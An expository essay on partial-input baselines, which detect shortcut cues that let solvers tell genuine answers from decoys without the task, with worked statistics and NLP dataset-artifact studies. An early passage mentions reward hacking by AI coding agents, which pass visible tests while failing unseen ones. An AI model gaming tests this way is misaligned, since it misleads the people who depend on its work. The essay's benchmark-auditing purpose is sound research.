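# Partial-input baselines for detecting shortcut cues that give decoys away

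## Decoys, genuine solutions and a detector that cannot see the task

A partial-input baseline is a classifier that tries to predict the right answer to a test item from only part of the item. Researchers in natural language processing build such classifiers to check whether a test measures what its makers intend. If a model can pass a reading comprehension test without seeing the passage, its score comes from something other than reading comprehension. The same check applies to any test in which a person or a machine must tell genuine solutions from decoys, which look like solutions by the visible criteria but fail the real objective.

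In tests of this kind, the tester sets a task, offers several candidates and uses the solver's pick to infer what the solver understands or is trying to achieve, which is harder to observe. A familiar example is the multiple-choice exam, where the decoys are the wrong options, which test-writers call distractors. Welbl, Liu and Gardner (2017), in *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*, found that thinking up reasonable distractors took more time than any other part of writing a question. A distractor has to be false, but it also has to fit the grammar of the question, belong to the same category as the right answer and suit the topic. Otherwise a solver can reject it without knowing the subject, as with "bingo" offered as the answer to a question about animals and energy.

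Tests of AI agents also use the gap between the visible criteria and the real objective, but to distinguish agents that pursue the score from agents that pursue the aim behind it. In programming, the visible criterion is a set of tests that the agent can run, and the objective is a working program. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking (scoring well on the measure without doing the job), sorts submissions by their results on the visible tests and on tests the agent never saw. Typically, a program is suspected of reward hacking if it passes every visible test but fails the unseen ones.

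*Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a benchmark for long-lived AI agents, deliberately pairs one right candidate with at least two decoys. Every decoy must have a "pull attribute", such as the lowest price or the highest rating, that attracts an agent that doesn't know the rule governing the choice. An agent that knows the rule should choose only the right candidate.

Picking the genuine candidate is evidence of understanding only if the solver has no other way to find it, an assumption testers seldom state. A shortcut cue breaks that assumption. It is a property of a candidate that predicts whether the candidate is a decoy without reference to the task context, which is the question, specification or other material the solver should judge it against. Careful design can introduce such a cue as easily as carelessness can. For example, if the decoys in a benchmark always have higher customer ratings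 than the genuine candidate, an agent that knows none of the rules could get a perfect score by picking the candidate with the lowest rating.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester writes 200 design tasks, each with one genuine proposal and three decoys. (The tasks and numbers are invented.) In one task, a town wants a footbridge over a river that floods every spring. In the brief, the town sets a span of twenty metres and a maximum cost, and explains that children must be able to reach the school on the far bank during the floods. All four proposals meet the span and cost requirements.

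| Proposal | Status | Words | Hedging words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A steel span on raised abutments, its deck roughly three metres above the banks, though the east side would probably need a soil survey first. | Genuine | 25 | 2 |
| A timber bridge level with the banks. It will last for decades. | Decoy | 12 | 0 |
| A floating pontoon, which is certain to be the cheapest choice. | Decoy | 11 | 0 |
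| A low concrete causeway that every walker will find easy to use. | Decoy | 12 | 0 |

In April the river would flood the timber bridge and the causeway, and someone would have to haul the pontoon ashore. An engineer could work that out from the brief and choose the steel span. But the text of that genuine proposal is also twice as long as the others and much more hedged. In a single task that may be an accident. If the tester writes every genuine proposal carefully, with caveats, and the decoys hastily, a solver that prefers long, cautious text will choose the steel span even if it doesn't know that rivers flood, and the tester will credit it with understanding the brief.

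To find out whether the habit appears in all 200 tasks, the tester builds a baseline. She deletes the brief from every task, along with anything else that might reveal it, such as a title or file name. She also shuffles the candidates in case she always wrote the genuine one first. She then uses her answer key to label the 800 candidates, 200 as genuine proposals and 600 as decoys.

When the tester splits the data for training and scoring, the four candidates for each task must stay together. In five-fold cross-validation, the tester divides the tasks into five groups of 40, trains the classifier on four groups (640 candidates), scores the remaining 160 candidates, and repeats until every group has been scored. Each candidate gets one score, from a classifier that never trained on its task. Other splits also work. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple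 Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained on a benchmark's own training set where one existed, and otherwise trained on a random half of the test and scored the other half.

The candidates for one task are kept together, either all in the training set or all outside it, because they share a vocabulary and sometimes whole phrases. If two decoys are near copies and only one is in the training set, a classifier can recognise the other from memory, and the score comes out too high. The score can also come out too low if, for example, the genuine footbridge proposal is the only candidate for its task outside the training set. Every footbridge proposal in the training set is then a decoy, and a classifier that memorises topic words will mark the genuine one down. Either way, the score doesn't measure a habit that carries over to new tasks.

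Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, therefore keep both answers to a question in the same fold. Folds can overlap in other ways too. In VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, several questions may concern the same video, so Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, report scores for folds grouped by scene or image as well as for random folds. The sensible rule is to group items by whatever material they share.

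Training can be very plain. Let the classifier use two numbers for each proposal, its length and its count of hedging words, both in standard deviations above or below the training average. Logistic regression, the simplest standard method, adds them up with weights that it fits to the labels,

s = −1.4 + 1.0 × length + 0.8 × hedging,

and turns the sum into a probability that the proposal is genuine, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). If the steel span lies 1.5 deviations above average in length and 1.2 in hedging, then s = 1.06 and p is about 0.74. A timber bridge at −0.5 and −0.6 gets s = −2.38 and a p of about 0.08. The classifier has no notion of a bridge. For each task outside the training set the tester takes the candidate with the highest p as its guess, and finds, let us say, that the guess is right in 124 tasks of 200, or 62%.

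### Chance, and the most common label

A blind pick among four candidates is right a quarter of the time, so guessing would get about 50 of 200 tasks correct, with a standard deviation of about six (the square root of 200 × 0.25 × 0.75). A result of 124 is twelve standard deviations above that. A tester who distrusts the formula can measure the chance level directly by reshuffling the labels within each task and rerunning the whole procedure many times. Namjoo and colleagues did this with pairs of answers, swapping "correct" and "incorrect" at random within each pair. They reported the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly drawn genuine solution scores above a randomly drawn decoy, so guessing gives 0.5. With swapped labels the AUC averaged 0.497, with a standard deviation of 0.017, compared with 0.715 for the true labels.

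The right comparison depends on the form of the guess. If the tester had asked the classifier for a verdict on each candidate separately, it could have answered "decoy" 800 times and been right 600 times. An accuracy of 75% would be worthless on that test, although 62% is a strong result when picking one candidate from four. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) examined a two-label data set on which the classifier reached 85% by giving every item the same label, which was correct for 85% of them. Namjoo and colleagues found the same problem in two of the benchmarks they audited, so they use AUC as their main measure because it does not depend on how many decoys there are for each genuine solution.

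The number of options also affects how far a score is above chance. Chandak and colleagues report 39% on MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions with four options, and 41% on its successor MMLU-Pro, which has ten. These scores are 14 and 31 points above chance. When the answers are numbers, for example, rather than shuffled options, uniform chance is too low a baseline. Brown and colleagues point out that more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2", so always guessing "2" does well on them. They compare their classifier's 43.0% on that benchmark with the 34.0% achievable from the answer frequencies within each type of question.

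### Three kinds of detector

The hypothesis-only classifier is a baseline for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. The classifier receives a single hypothesis without its premise, rather than a set of rival candidates, and must name the relation. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, and the contradicting hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". People paid to write contradictions often use "not", so a classifier can learn to associate the word with contradiction without seeing the premise. Gururangan and colleagues used an off-the-shelf program that treats a sentence as a bag of single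 words and word pairs, and it labelled about two thirds of one large data set correctly. Poliak and colleagues instead used a neural network that normally encodes both sentences, but gave it only the hypothesis.

An answer-only classifier for multiple-choice tests sees one or all of the options but not the question. In Chandak and colleagues' version, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, receives all the options and learns from labelled examples to pick the correct one. Because it is not told which cues to look for, it may find some that no researcher would have thought of, but its output does not identify them. A language model also has factual knowledge about the world.

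A surface-feature classifier uses a short list of countable properties. Namjoo and colleagues use six: the number of negations, whether the answer opens with one, the rate of hedging words, the number of words, their average length and the variety of the vocabulary. They tested logistic regression on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions whose current form pairs a true answer with a false one for each of 790 questions. It classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, against 50% by chance. The short list makes it easy to find which features matter. Dropping the count of negations lowered accuracy to 62.5%, while dropping any other single feature lowered it by less than one point. However, the classifier misses cues outside the list. Chandak and colleagues' language model reached 83% on the same form of TruthfulQA, though the two figures are not strictly comparable, since the language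 model chose between two answers and the logistic regression judged each answer alone.

Whether the detector judges each candidate alone or beside its rivals should be decided separately. Suppose footbridge proposals run to about 20 words and hospital rotas to about 90, and the genuine proposal is the longest in every task. Word count is then a poor guide to which proposals are genuine, because even the shortest rota is longer than any footbridge proposal. Ranking the proposals within a task by length always identifies the genuine one, but only a detector that receives the whole set can do this.

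A detector that sees only one candidate at a time cannot detect odd-one-out cues. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, gives an example with the options soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A solver may choose the soda because it is the only drink, but the words "soda can" alone give no sign that the option is correct. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examines an item in which one option differed in kind from the rest. Language models could answer it without the question, but no longer could once the researchers made the options alike.

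It seems best, then, to give the detector exactly what the solver will get, minus the task context. The detector should get all the candidates at once if the solver does. When the solver gets them one at a time, a cue that appears only when candidates are compared can't help it much, so a detector given the whole set would raise a false alarm.

### Where the method came from

The standard method dates from 2018, when Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues each published work on inference data. Poliak and colleagues cite earlier work, from 2017, on a test in which the solver picks the better of two endings to a short story. A linear classifier that ignored the story and used the style of the endings beat every system then known. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020) treats partial baselines as a family that includes experiments that mask or shuffle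 the words of the input.

Educational testers had found the same thing with people. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave college undergraduates SAT reading questions without the passages, and the students scored well above chance. When the College Board revised the test, its researchers Donald Powers and Susan Wilson tried the questions without passages on 350 high school juniors. Education Week (1994) reported that these students also beat chance, but did worse than the 10,000 who had read the passages, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions. Katz and his colleagues had concluded that the reading task substantially measures things other than reading comprehension. Freedle and Kostin disputed this interpretation in 1994, and the original group replied in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*.

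## What a detector's accuracy proves and what it leaves open

Katz's group and its critics disagreed about what a score obtained without the passage means, and part of that question has a mathematical answer. A detector's accuracy sets a minimum on how much the genuine solutions differ from the decoys, but no maximum. The two may therefore differ a great deal even when a detector fails to tell them apart.

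### From accuracy to separability

Suppose the tester from the footbridge example keeps writing proposals indefinitely, half of them genuine and half decoys. Let P be the distribution of the genuine texts and Q the distribution of the decoys. For any set A of possible texts, P(A) is the chance that a genuine proposal is in A, and Q(A) is the chance that a decoy is. The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest value of P(A) − Q(A) over all sets A. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. If 70% of genuine proposals and 30% of decoys contain a hedging word, then letting A be the texts with a hedging word gives a difference of 0.4, so TV(P, Q) is at least 0.4.

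Now take any detector, and let A be the texts that it calls genuine. It is right about a genuine proposal with probability P(A) and right about a decoy with probability 1 − Q(A). Half the texts are of each kind, so

accuracy = ½ P(A) + ½ (1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½ (P(A) − Q(A)).

The gap in the last bracket cannot exceed TV, so no detector can be right more often than (1 + TV)/2. The best possible detector reaches this limit by calling a text genuine whenever it is more likely under P than under Q, because doing so widens the gap, and doing the same for a text more likely under Q would narrow it. Conversely, if a detector's true accuracy is a, TV is at least 2a − 1. If a detector is right 70% of the time, for example, TV is at least 0.4, however the detector works.

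The same result appears in several fields. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) derives the limit of (1 + TV)/2 for a program that must choose between two actions. Work on detecting machine-made images, such as *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025), calls it Le Cam's lemma and states that the false-alarm rate and the miss rate must add up to at least 1 − TV. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies it to software that flags machine-written text, where the rate of correct flags can exceed the rate of false flags by at most TV.

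A tester with unequal numbers of genuine solutions and decoys should compare those two rates, since neither depends on the proportions. If her detector marks 120 of 200 genuine proposals (60%) and 150 of 600 decoys (25%) as genuine, TV is at least the difference, 0.35. If a detector always answers "decoy", both rates are zero, so the lower bound on TV is also zero.

Chandak and colleagues point out that any single classifier gives only a lower bound on separability. Suppose every genuine proposal had an even number of letters and every decoy an odd number. TV would be 1, and a detector that checked for this would never be wrong, but the logistic regression on length and hedging could still score 50%.

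### AUC and matched pairs

AUC is a detector's accuracy at picking the genuine solution from a pair when the genuine solution and the decoy are drawn independently. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) gives ½ + TV − TV²/2 as the upper limit on AUC and constructs a pair of distributions for which a detector reaches it. Solving for TV gives a minimum of 1 − √(2(1 − AUC)). Taken at face value, the AUC of 0.715 that Namjoo and colleagues measured on TruthfulQA implies a TV of at least 0.245, while their accuracy of 68.9% implies at least 0.378. Both figures are minimums, so they don't conflict, and the higher one is more informative.

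A solver in a multiple-choice test, by contrast, compares candidates for the same task, which are matched rather than drawn independently. In an invented example, ten tasks each have one genuine proposal and one decoy. The decoys are 20, 30, 40 and so on up to 110 words long, and each genuine proposal is two words longer than its decoy. A solver who picks the longer proposal is right in every task. But if we pair each genuine proposal with all ten decoys, the genuine one is longer in only 55 of the 100 pairings, so length has an AUC of 0.55. A tester who looked only at the AUC would wrongly conclude that length hardly mattered.

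An AUC pooled across tasks can also overstate how well a cue identifies the genuine proposal within each task. If the genuine proposal has 90 words and the decoy 10 in five of the tasks, and the genuine proposal has 50 and the decoy 51 in the other five, length has an AUC of 0.75. Yet picking the longer proposal within each task is right five times out of ten, no better than chance.

If the solver chooses within tasks, the detector's accuracy within tasks is the figure to report. The total variation bound still applies to a detector that reads two candidates side by side, but P is now the distribution of pairs with the genuine proposal first, and Q is the distribution of pairs with it second.

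### More than two options

With n options, blind guessing is right 1/n of the time, and a common correction rescales accuracy so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1:

k = (a − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n).

For two options this is 2a − 1, the same as the minimum for TV. The usual interpretation is that the detector can identify the answer in a share k of the tasks and guesses blindly in the rest, so a = k + (1 − k)/n. The footbridge classifier's 62% on four options becomes (0.62 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.49. Under this interpretation, it could identify the answer in about 99 of the 200 tasks and guessed in the other 101, getting about 25 of those right by chance.

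Detectors rarely work like that. One that always ruled out two of the three decoys and guessed between the remaining two options would be right half the time and have a rescaled score of 0.33, without identifying any answer for certain. A weak cue in every question can produce the same accuracy as a decisive cue in some of them. The rescaled score therefore isn't a count of broken questions, but it is useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options. Chandak and colleagues' 39% on MMLU becomes 0.19, and their 41% on MMLU-Pro becomes 0.34.

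### Ruling out luck

All the formulas so far use true accuracy, which is the accuracy a detector would reach on an endless supply of tasks. A tester has a finite number. If a detector is right about 60 candidates out of 100 where chance is 50%, the binomial distribution puts the probability of doing at least that well by luck at about 0.028, below the customary 0.05. But by the usual normal approximation, the tester can be 95% confident only that true accuracy is above roughly 52%. That implies a TV of at least 0.04, whereas the raw score suggests 0.2.

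She can also fool herself by trying many detectors. If she tries twenty on data without any cue, and their scores are independent, the chance that at least one gets 60 or more out of 100 right is about 44%. Detectors trained on the same texts tend to make the same errors, so the real figure would be lower, though still far above the 0.028 for a single detector. The Bonferroni correction, a crude remedy, divides the threshold by the number of attempts. With twenty attempts, she should require a probability below 0.0025, which takes at least 65 correct answers out of 100. It is better to choose among detectors using the training data alone and score only the winner on the held-out tasks.

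Grouping weakens the evidence by a comparable amount. Suppose the 100 candidates are 25 sets of four near-copies, and the detector is right or wrong about each set as a whole. She then has 25 independent results, 15 of them correct, and guessing would do at least that well 21% of the time. Namjoo and colleagues allow for grouping when they audit a trimmed version of TruthfulQA with 476 of its 790 pairs of answers. They resample clusters of answers to get a 95% interval for the AUC, and swap labels within pairs to get the probability of doing at least as well by chance. The AUC is 0.528, with an interval of 0.503 to 0.557 and a probability of 0.048. The result is borderline, as they intended when they chose a subset at the edge of what their audit can detect.

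Statisticians call this procedure a classifier two-sample test. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) study the general version, which compares the classifier's accuracy on held-out data with the accuracy expected from random guessing. One advantage over older tests is that the user doesn't have to choose in advance which difference to look for. In one of their experiments, the two samples had the same mean and spread, but one came from a normal distribution and the other from Student's t, a bell curve with heavier tails. The Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, which compares average ranks, did worst because the averages matched. A small neural network was among the best. Likewise, genuine proposals and decoys could have the same average length and still be distinguishable by length,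 if the decoys were always either very short or very long.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give an approximate formula for power, the chance that the test detects a difference that exists. For a detector with a true accuracy of 55%, scored on 100 candidates at the 0.05 level, the power is about 26%, so the tester would miss a real cue about three times in four. With 1,000 candidates, the power rises to 94%. A flexible classifier may find subtler patterns and so reach a higher true accuracy, but it needs more training data, which leaves fewer candidates for the test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that when they write "accept" the hypothesis of no difference, they mean "fail to reject" it, which is a sensible way to read any detector's failure.

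Accuracy is also a coarse statistic, because it counts a correct guess at 51% confidence the same as one at 99%. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) instead builds its test on the classifier's probabilities. An ideal classifier's odds for a text equal the ratio of the text's likelihoods under the two distributions, times a known constant, so the test approximates the likelihood ratio test.

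A cue that is too faint to help with a single text can still be detected reliably across many texts. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the best attainable AUC rises with the number of texts known to come from one source, even when TV for a single text is small. The number needed for reliable detection grows in proportion to 1/TV². A highly significant result on 20,000 candidates may therefore come from a cue that would barely help a solver on any one task. Testers can judge how much a cue helps from the detector's accuracy but not from the p-value, which only measures how sure they can be that the cue exists.

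### Cues that a detector cannot use

The example of odd and even letter counts showed that texts can carry a cue that a particular detector can't use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes this idea precise, using the example of an opponent's encrypted messages. In Claude Shannon's classical theory, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they contain practically no usable information for anyone without the key.

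Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of predictors, such as all logistic regressions on six features or all versions of a given neural network. Each predictor assigns probabilities to the labels, and its loss on an item is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the true label. Write H(Y) for the lowest average loss that any member of V can achieve without the input, and H(Y|X) for the lowest with it. The usable information is the difference,

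I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

measured in bits. It is never negative, and it is zero when the input and the label are independent. If V contains every possible function, it equals Shannon's mutual information. But it can also be zero or close to it when the input determines the label completely, and this is the case that matters for a failed detector. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about the internal representations of neural networks, which may encode a label in so tangled a form that a simple predictor gets little from it.

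Processing the text, for example by decrypting it, can increase the usable information but not the Shannon information. A linear classifier that learns nothing from raw characters may do well when it is given a count of the negations, so a detector's result depends on the choice of features as well as on the texts.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, turned the definition into a measurement. They trained one copy of a model on the inputs and another on empty strings, then compared the two on held-out items. The same comparison works for a single item. In the footbridge data, a quarter of the candidates are genuine, so a detector with no text would give the steel span a probability of 0.25. The logistic regression gave it 0.74, a gain of log₂(0.74/0.25), or about 1.6 bits. The value is negative when the text leads the detector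 away from the right label. Testers can sort tasks by these values to decide which to rewrite first.

Their main example is SNLI, a large Stanford collection of sentence pairs labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. For BERT, an early language model, the two sentences together contain on average between 1.06 and 1.31 bits of usable information about the label, depending on the class. The hypothesis alone contains roughly half as much, between 0.55 and 0.59 bits, and the premise alone contains almost nothing. Usable information has an advantage over accuracy as a score for a partial-input baseline because it takes label frequency into account. It also reacts sooner to overfitting. After ten rounds of training, accuracy on SNLI had fallen only slightly from its peak, while usable information was at its lowest, because the models assigned less probability to the right label long before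 they began to predict a wrong one.

### Cues that neither part contains

A stronger detector and more data would fix the failures discussed so far, but neither helps when the cue lies in the relation between the candidate and the task context. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built two data sets to demonstrate this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. For the simpler one, they copied every SNLI example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only classifier can't beat chance on this data because it sees each hypothesis with all three labels, while a model that reads the premise can find the correct label stated there.

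A premise-only baseline would expose that trick at once. In their other construction, neither sentence gives anything away. The authors put one of the code words A, C and E in each premise and one of B, D and F in each hypothesis, and the combination fixes the label:

| | Hypothesis contains B | Hypothesis contains D | Hypothesis contains F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise contains A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
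| Premise contains C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Premise contains E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so someone who knows only the hypothesis's word or only the premise's word still faces three equally likely labels. If the nine combinations make up the entire data set, no partial-input model can do better than one in three. The distribution of hypotheses is the same for all three labels, so the TV between any two of them is exactly 0. But a model with both words can memorise the nine cells and score 100% without understanding a sentence. The detector's failure correctly shows that the hypotheses alone don't give away the labels, but the data set is still worthless as a test of inference.

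Real tests have milder forms of this problem. If the decoy writer keeps borrowing nouns from the brief, a solver can reject whichever proposal repeats the brief most, and a detector that isn't given the brief can't pick up this cue. Schlegel and colleagues reproduce a count from an inference data set. Among the pairs that fit a simple pattern of word overlap between premise and hypothesis, 2,158 were labeled entailment and 261 were not. A hypothesis-only classifier can't use this overlap because it isn't given the premise.

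Feng and colleagues looked for such cues in SNLI itself. Their BERT-based classifier was right on 88.28% of examples with both sentences and on 70.10% with the hypothesis alone. When they added one word to the hypothesis, the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%. The 4.5-point gain amounts to 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model misclassified, which researchers had been treating as the "hard" part of the data. In one case the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The model predicted entailment from the hypothesis alone but correctly predicted contradiction with the noun added, and the most similar training examples included children smiling at cameras.

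The authors count all of this as cheating because the extra word looks useless to a human reader. That is convincing for "camera", but less so for their other example, in which the noun "train" comes from a premise about a toy train and the hypothesis says that a boy is playing with toys. The word "train" is weak evidence of toys, and using weak evidence is not the same as exploiting an accident of the data. Some of the 15% is probably legitimate inference from a fragment of the premise.

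### Whether a cue can be legitimate

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) define a competency problem as one in which no single feature of the input, such as the presence of a word, changes the odds of any label. They argue that language understanding is such a problem, so they treat every single-feature cue as illegitimate. In film reviews, the word "amazing" usually goes with praise, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or appear in a sarcastic remark, and judges the whole sentence. A model that relies on the word alone has learned something about the habits of reviewers. They accept that this is useful for sorting reviews, but object to treating the model's score as a measure of understanding.

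Gardner and colleagues also explain how cues arise. If a word appears equally often under two labels, and the people collecting the data discard a share r of the negative texts that contain it, then 1 − r negative texts remain for every positive one, and the positive share is 1/(2 − r). Discarding one in ten raises that share from 50% to 52.6%. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't bring it back to 50%, and it makes the bias easier to detect. They tested all 28,000 words in SNLI with a Bonferroni correction, which in effect requires a deviation of about five standard errors. With two labels, the positive share would have to reach 75% for a word that appears 100 times, but only 52.5% for one that appears 10,000 times. As a result, they found far more suspicious words than earlier studies had, including neutral ones such as "for", "to" and "near".

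Applied to decoys, the argument would count any property that predicts a candidate's status without the task as a flaw, even though some candidates are bad in any context. A cardboard footbridge, for example, would fail over any river. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object on these grounds to removing every correlation. People understand language partly through defaults, such as that elephants are taller than zebras or that a gift makes its recipient happy. These defaults have exceptions, but a reader without the defaults would understand less. If a data set contains as many small elephants as large ones, knowing that elephants are usually large no longer improves the score.

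They also raise a logical difficulty. Suppose "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. No single word predicts the label, but each pair of words does. A model that memorised the pairs would fail on "not very good". The obvious fix is to balance pairs too, then triples, and so on, until nothing remains to learn. This is a serious objection to balancing whole inputs, but a weaker one to partial-input baselines, because a tester can remove every cue from the candidates and leave their relation to the task intact. The code words in Feng and colleagues' data set do this in a way that has no practical use. VQA 2.0, a collection of questions about pictures, does it usefully by pairing each question with two images that call for different answers.

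Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, separates two properties that Gardner and colleagues treat as one, which are whether a feature predicts the label and whether changing the feature would change the label. If the reviewers in a data set like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict praise in "the pizza was amazing". The sentence is still praise if "pizza" becomes "movie", but not if "amazing" becomes "greasy", so only "pizza" is a spurious cue in the causal sense. He also shows the reverse case, in which negation is so evenly spread that neither the verb phrase nor the adjective predicts the label, although changing either would flip it. Such perfect balance is very rare, so nearly every feature will correlate with the label to some extent, and identifying the correlations that matter takes knowledge of the subject as well as statistics. Gardner and colleagues make a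 similar concession in a data set on whether a phrase belongs with the verb or the noun before it. They exempt "have … of" from their list of artifacts because "of" attaches to "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic English.

By Eisenstein's criterion, length and hedging are spurious cues in the footbridge example, because adding twenty cautious words to the timber proposal leaves it a decoy. Deck height does matter, but only because of the floods in the brief, which mean that the steel span would stop being a solution if its deck were lowered to the level of the banks. A cardboard deck is a third case, since it makes a proposal bad and any engineer could tell without the brief. Whether it spoils the test depends on what the tester wants to measure. Rejecting cardboard is part of the skill in an exam on building materials, but a cardboard decoy does not help test whether the solver has understood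 this particular town's needs, because a solver can reject it without having read about the floods or the school. It seems right to keep calling it a shortcut cue in the second test, even though the engineering reason for rejecting it is sound.

### Three separate claims

Reports of a successful detector often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that the sets are separable, meaning that something in the candidates distinguishes genuine solutions from decoys. An accuracy a that is reliably above chance on held-out tasks establishes this, and 2a − 1 is a lower bound on how separable the sets are. As Schlegel and colleagues note, the accuracy doesn't identify the cue.

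A detector's accuracy leaves open whether a given solver could exploit the difference, because that depends on the solver's abilities and on what it has had a chance to learn. The footbridge detector learned from 640 labelled candidates that long and cautious proposals tend to be the genuine ones. A solver that has seen no labelled examples may notice the differences in length without knowing whether the longer proposals are more likely to be genuine. For example, the language model that scored 41% on MMLU-Pro's options after Chandak and colleagues trained it scored 23% when they only prompted it, with chance at 10%. A solver can also be more capable than the detector and use cues that the detector missed.

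The strongest claim is that the solver exploits the cue when it sees the full task. Chandak and colleagues caution that it may not. Agreement between solver and detector doesn't settle the question either. Suppose a solver picks the right footbridge proposal in 190 of the 200 tasks purely by reading the briefs. If its ten mistakes fall at random, it will also be right in about 118 of the 124 tasks that the detector got right, without using length. *BenchMarker* illustrates the importance of how a model reaches its answer. Models scored much higher on questions that they could also answer from the choices alone, but slightly lower on questions that the toolkit flagged as containing shortcuts. To find out whether the footbridge solver uses length, the tester would have to change the length of the proposals without changing their merits and see whether the solver's choices change.

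## Classifiers trained on human-written decoys

The simplest way to show that genuine solutions and decoys can be told apart is to train a classifier on labelled examples of both. Researchers first did this with tests for which people had been asked to write wrong answers. Their studies also suggest that many cues come from habits people fall into when they have to write one false sentence after another, and that the instructions often prompt those habits.

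### Wrong endings to short stories

The story cloze task, which appeared in 2016, tests computer programs for common sense. A program reads the first four sentences of a story and picks the better of two endings. The designers showed the four sentences to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and asked each worker to write a right ending and a wrong one. Both had to involve a character from the story and sound realistic when read alone. In one story, John acts silly to impress a woman at work, who tells him to grow up. In the right ending she gives him a second chance, and in the wrong one he is happy about the rejection.

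The designers had the same worker write both endings to each story, so a program could not succeed by telling one author from another, and they tried nine simple baselines, all of which scored close to chance. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, could still tell right endings from wrong ones without the stories. They trained a logistic regression on 3,366 endings, using each ending's length, its four-character strings and its sequences of up to five words. In the word sequences, they replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with part-of-speech labels, which removed much of the subject matter. The classifier labeled 64.5% of single endings correctly. When it compared the two endings written for each story, it picked the right one 72.4% of the time. Chance is 50% in both cases. A language model that read the stories reached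 67.7% on the same pairs.

Pairs are easier to classify than single endings, mainly because two texts carry more evidence than one. If the scores of right and wrong endings followed bell curves of equal width, and the two endings in a pair were unrelated, a classifier that got 64.5% of single endings right would get about 70% of pairs right. Cai, Tu and Gimpel reached 72.5% from the endings alone in *Pay Attention to the Ending* (2017) and estimated that people could reach 78%. They attributed the human score to sentiment, negation and some endings being more likely than others regardless of the story.

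Schwartz and colleagues found small stylistic cues. Wrong endings more often began with a name and ended with a common noun, while right endings used "and", adjectives and infinitives more often. Length hardly differed, at 8.47 words for wrong endings and 8.75 for right ones.

Another of their comparisons used each story's original ending, written by the person who wrote the rest of the story, and the right ending that a worker added later. The two are equally coherent, yet the same kind of classifier told them apart 68.5% of the time, more often than it told right endings from wrong ones. The difference in writing task was therefore enough to separate two sets of coherent endings. A similar difference could explain how the classifier separated right endings from wrong ones, even if it detected nothing about incoherence.

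If the writing task leaves stylistic cues in the text, better instructions might prevent them. Schwartz and colleagues tried their classifier on COPA, an older test in which the solver picks the likelier cause or effect of an event. Its designers had told the writers to be brief and to avoid proper names and slang. The classifier scored 53.2%, close to chance. This result is encouraging, but COPA has only 1,000 examples, and Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that having so little data may explain part of the difference.

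### Contradictions written to order

For SNLI, workers saw a photo caption and had to write three new sentences: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on these sentences alone, and it chose the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a successor that takes its premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other sources, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

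Gururangan and colleagues traced the cues to a few shortcuts that workers used to write sentences quickly. To write a true sentence, workers made the caption vaguer, for example by changing a dog to an animal or a beach to the outdoors. To write one that might be true, they added a motive or a cause. To write a false one, they negated something or chose an incompatible activity, such as sleeping, which rules out nearly any other activity. These shortcuts also affected length. Sentences that might be true have a median of nine words, while 60% of the definitely true ones have seven or fewer. Some workers apparently wrote true sentences just by deleting words from the caption, since 8.8% of the true sentences use only words from the caption, compared with 0.2% of the others.

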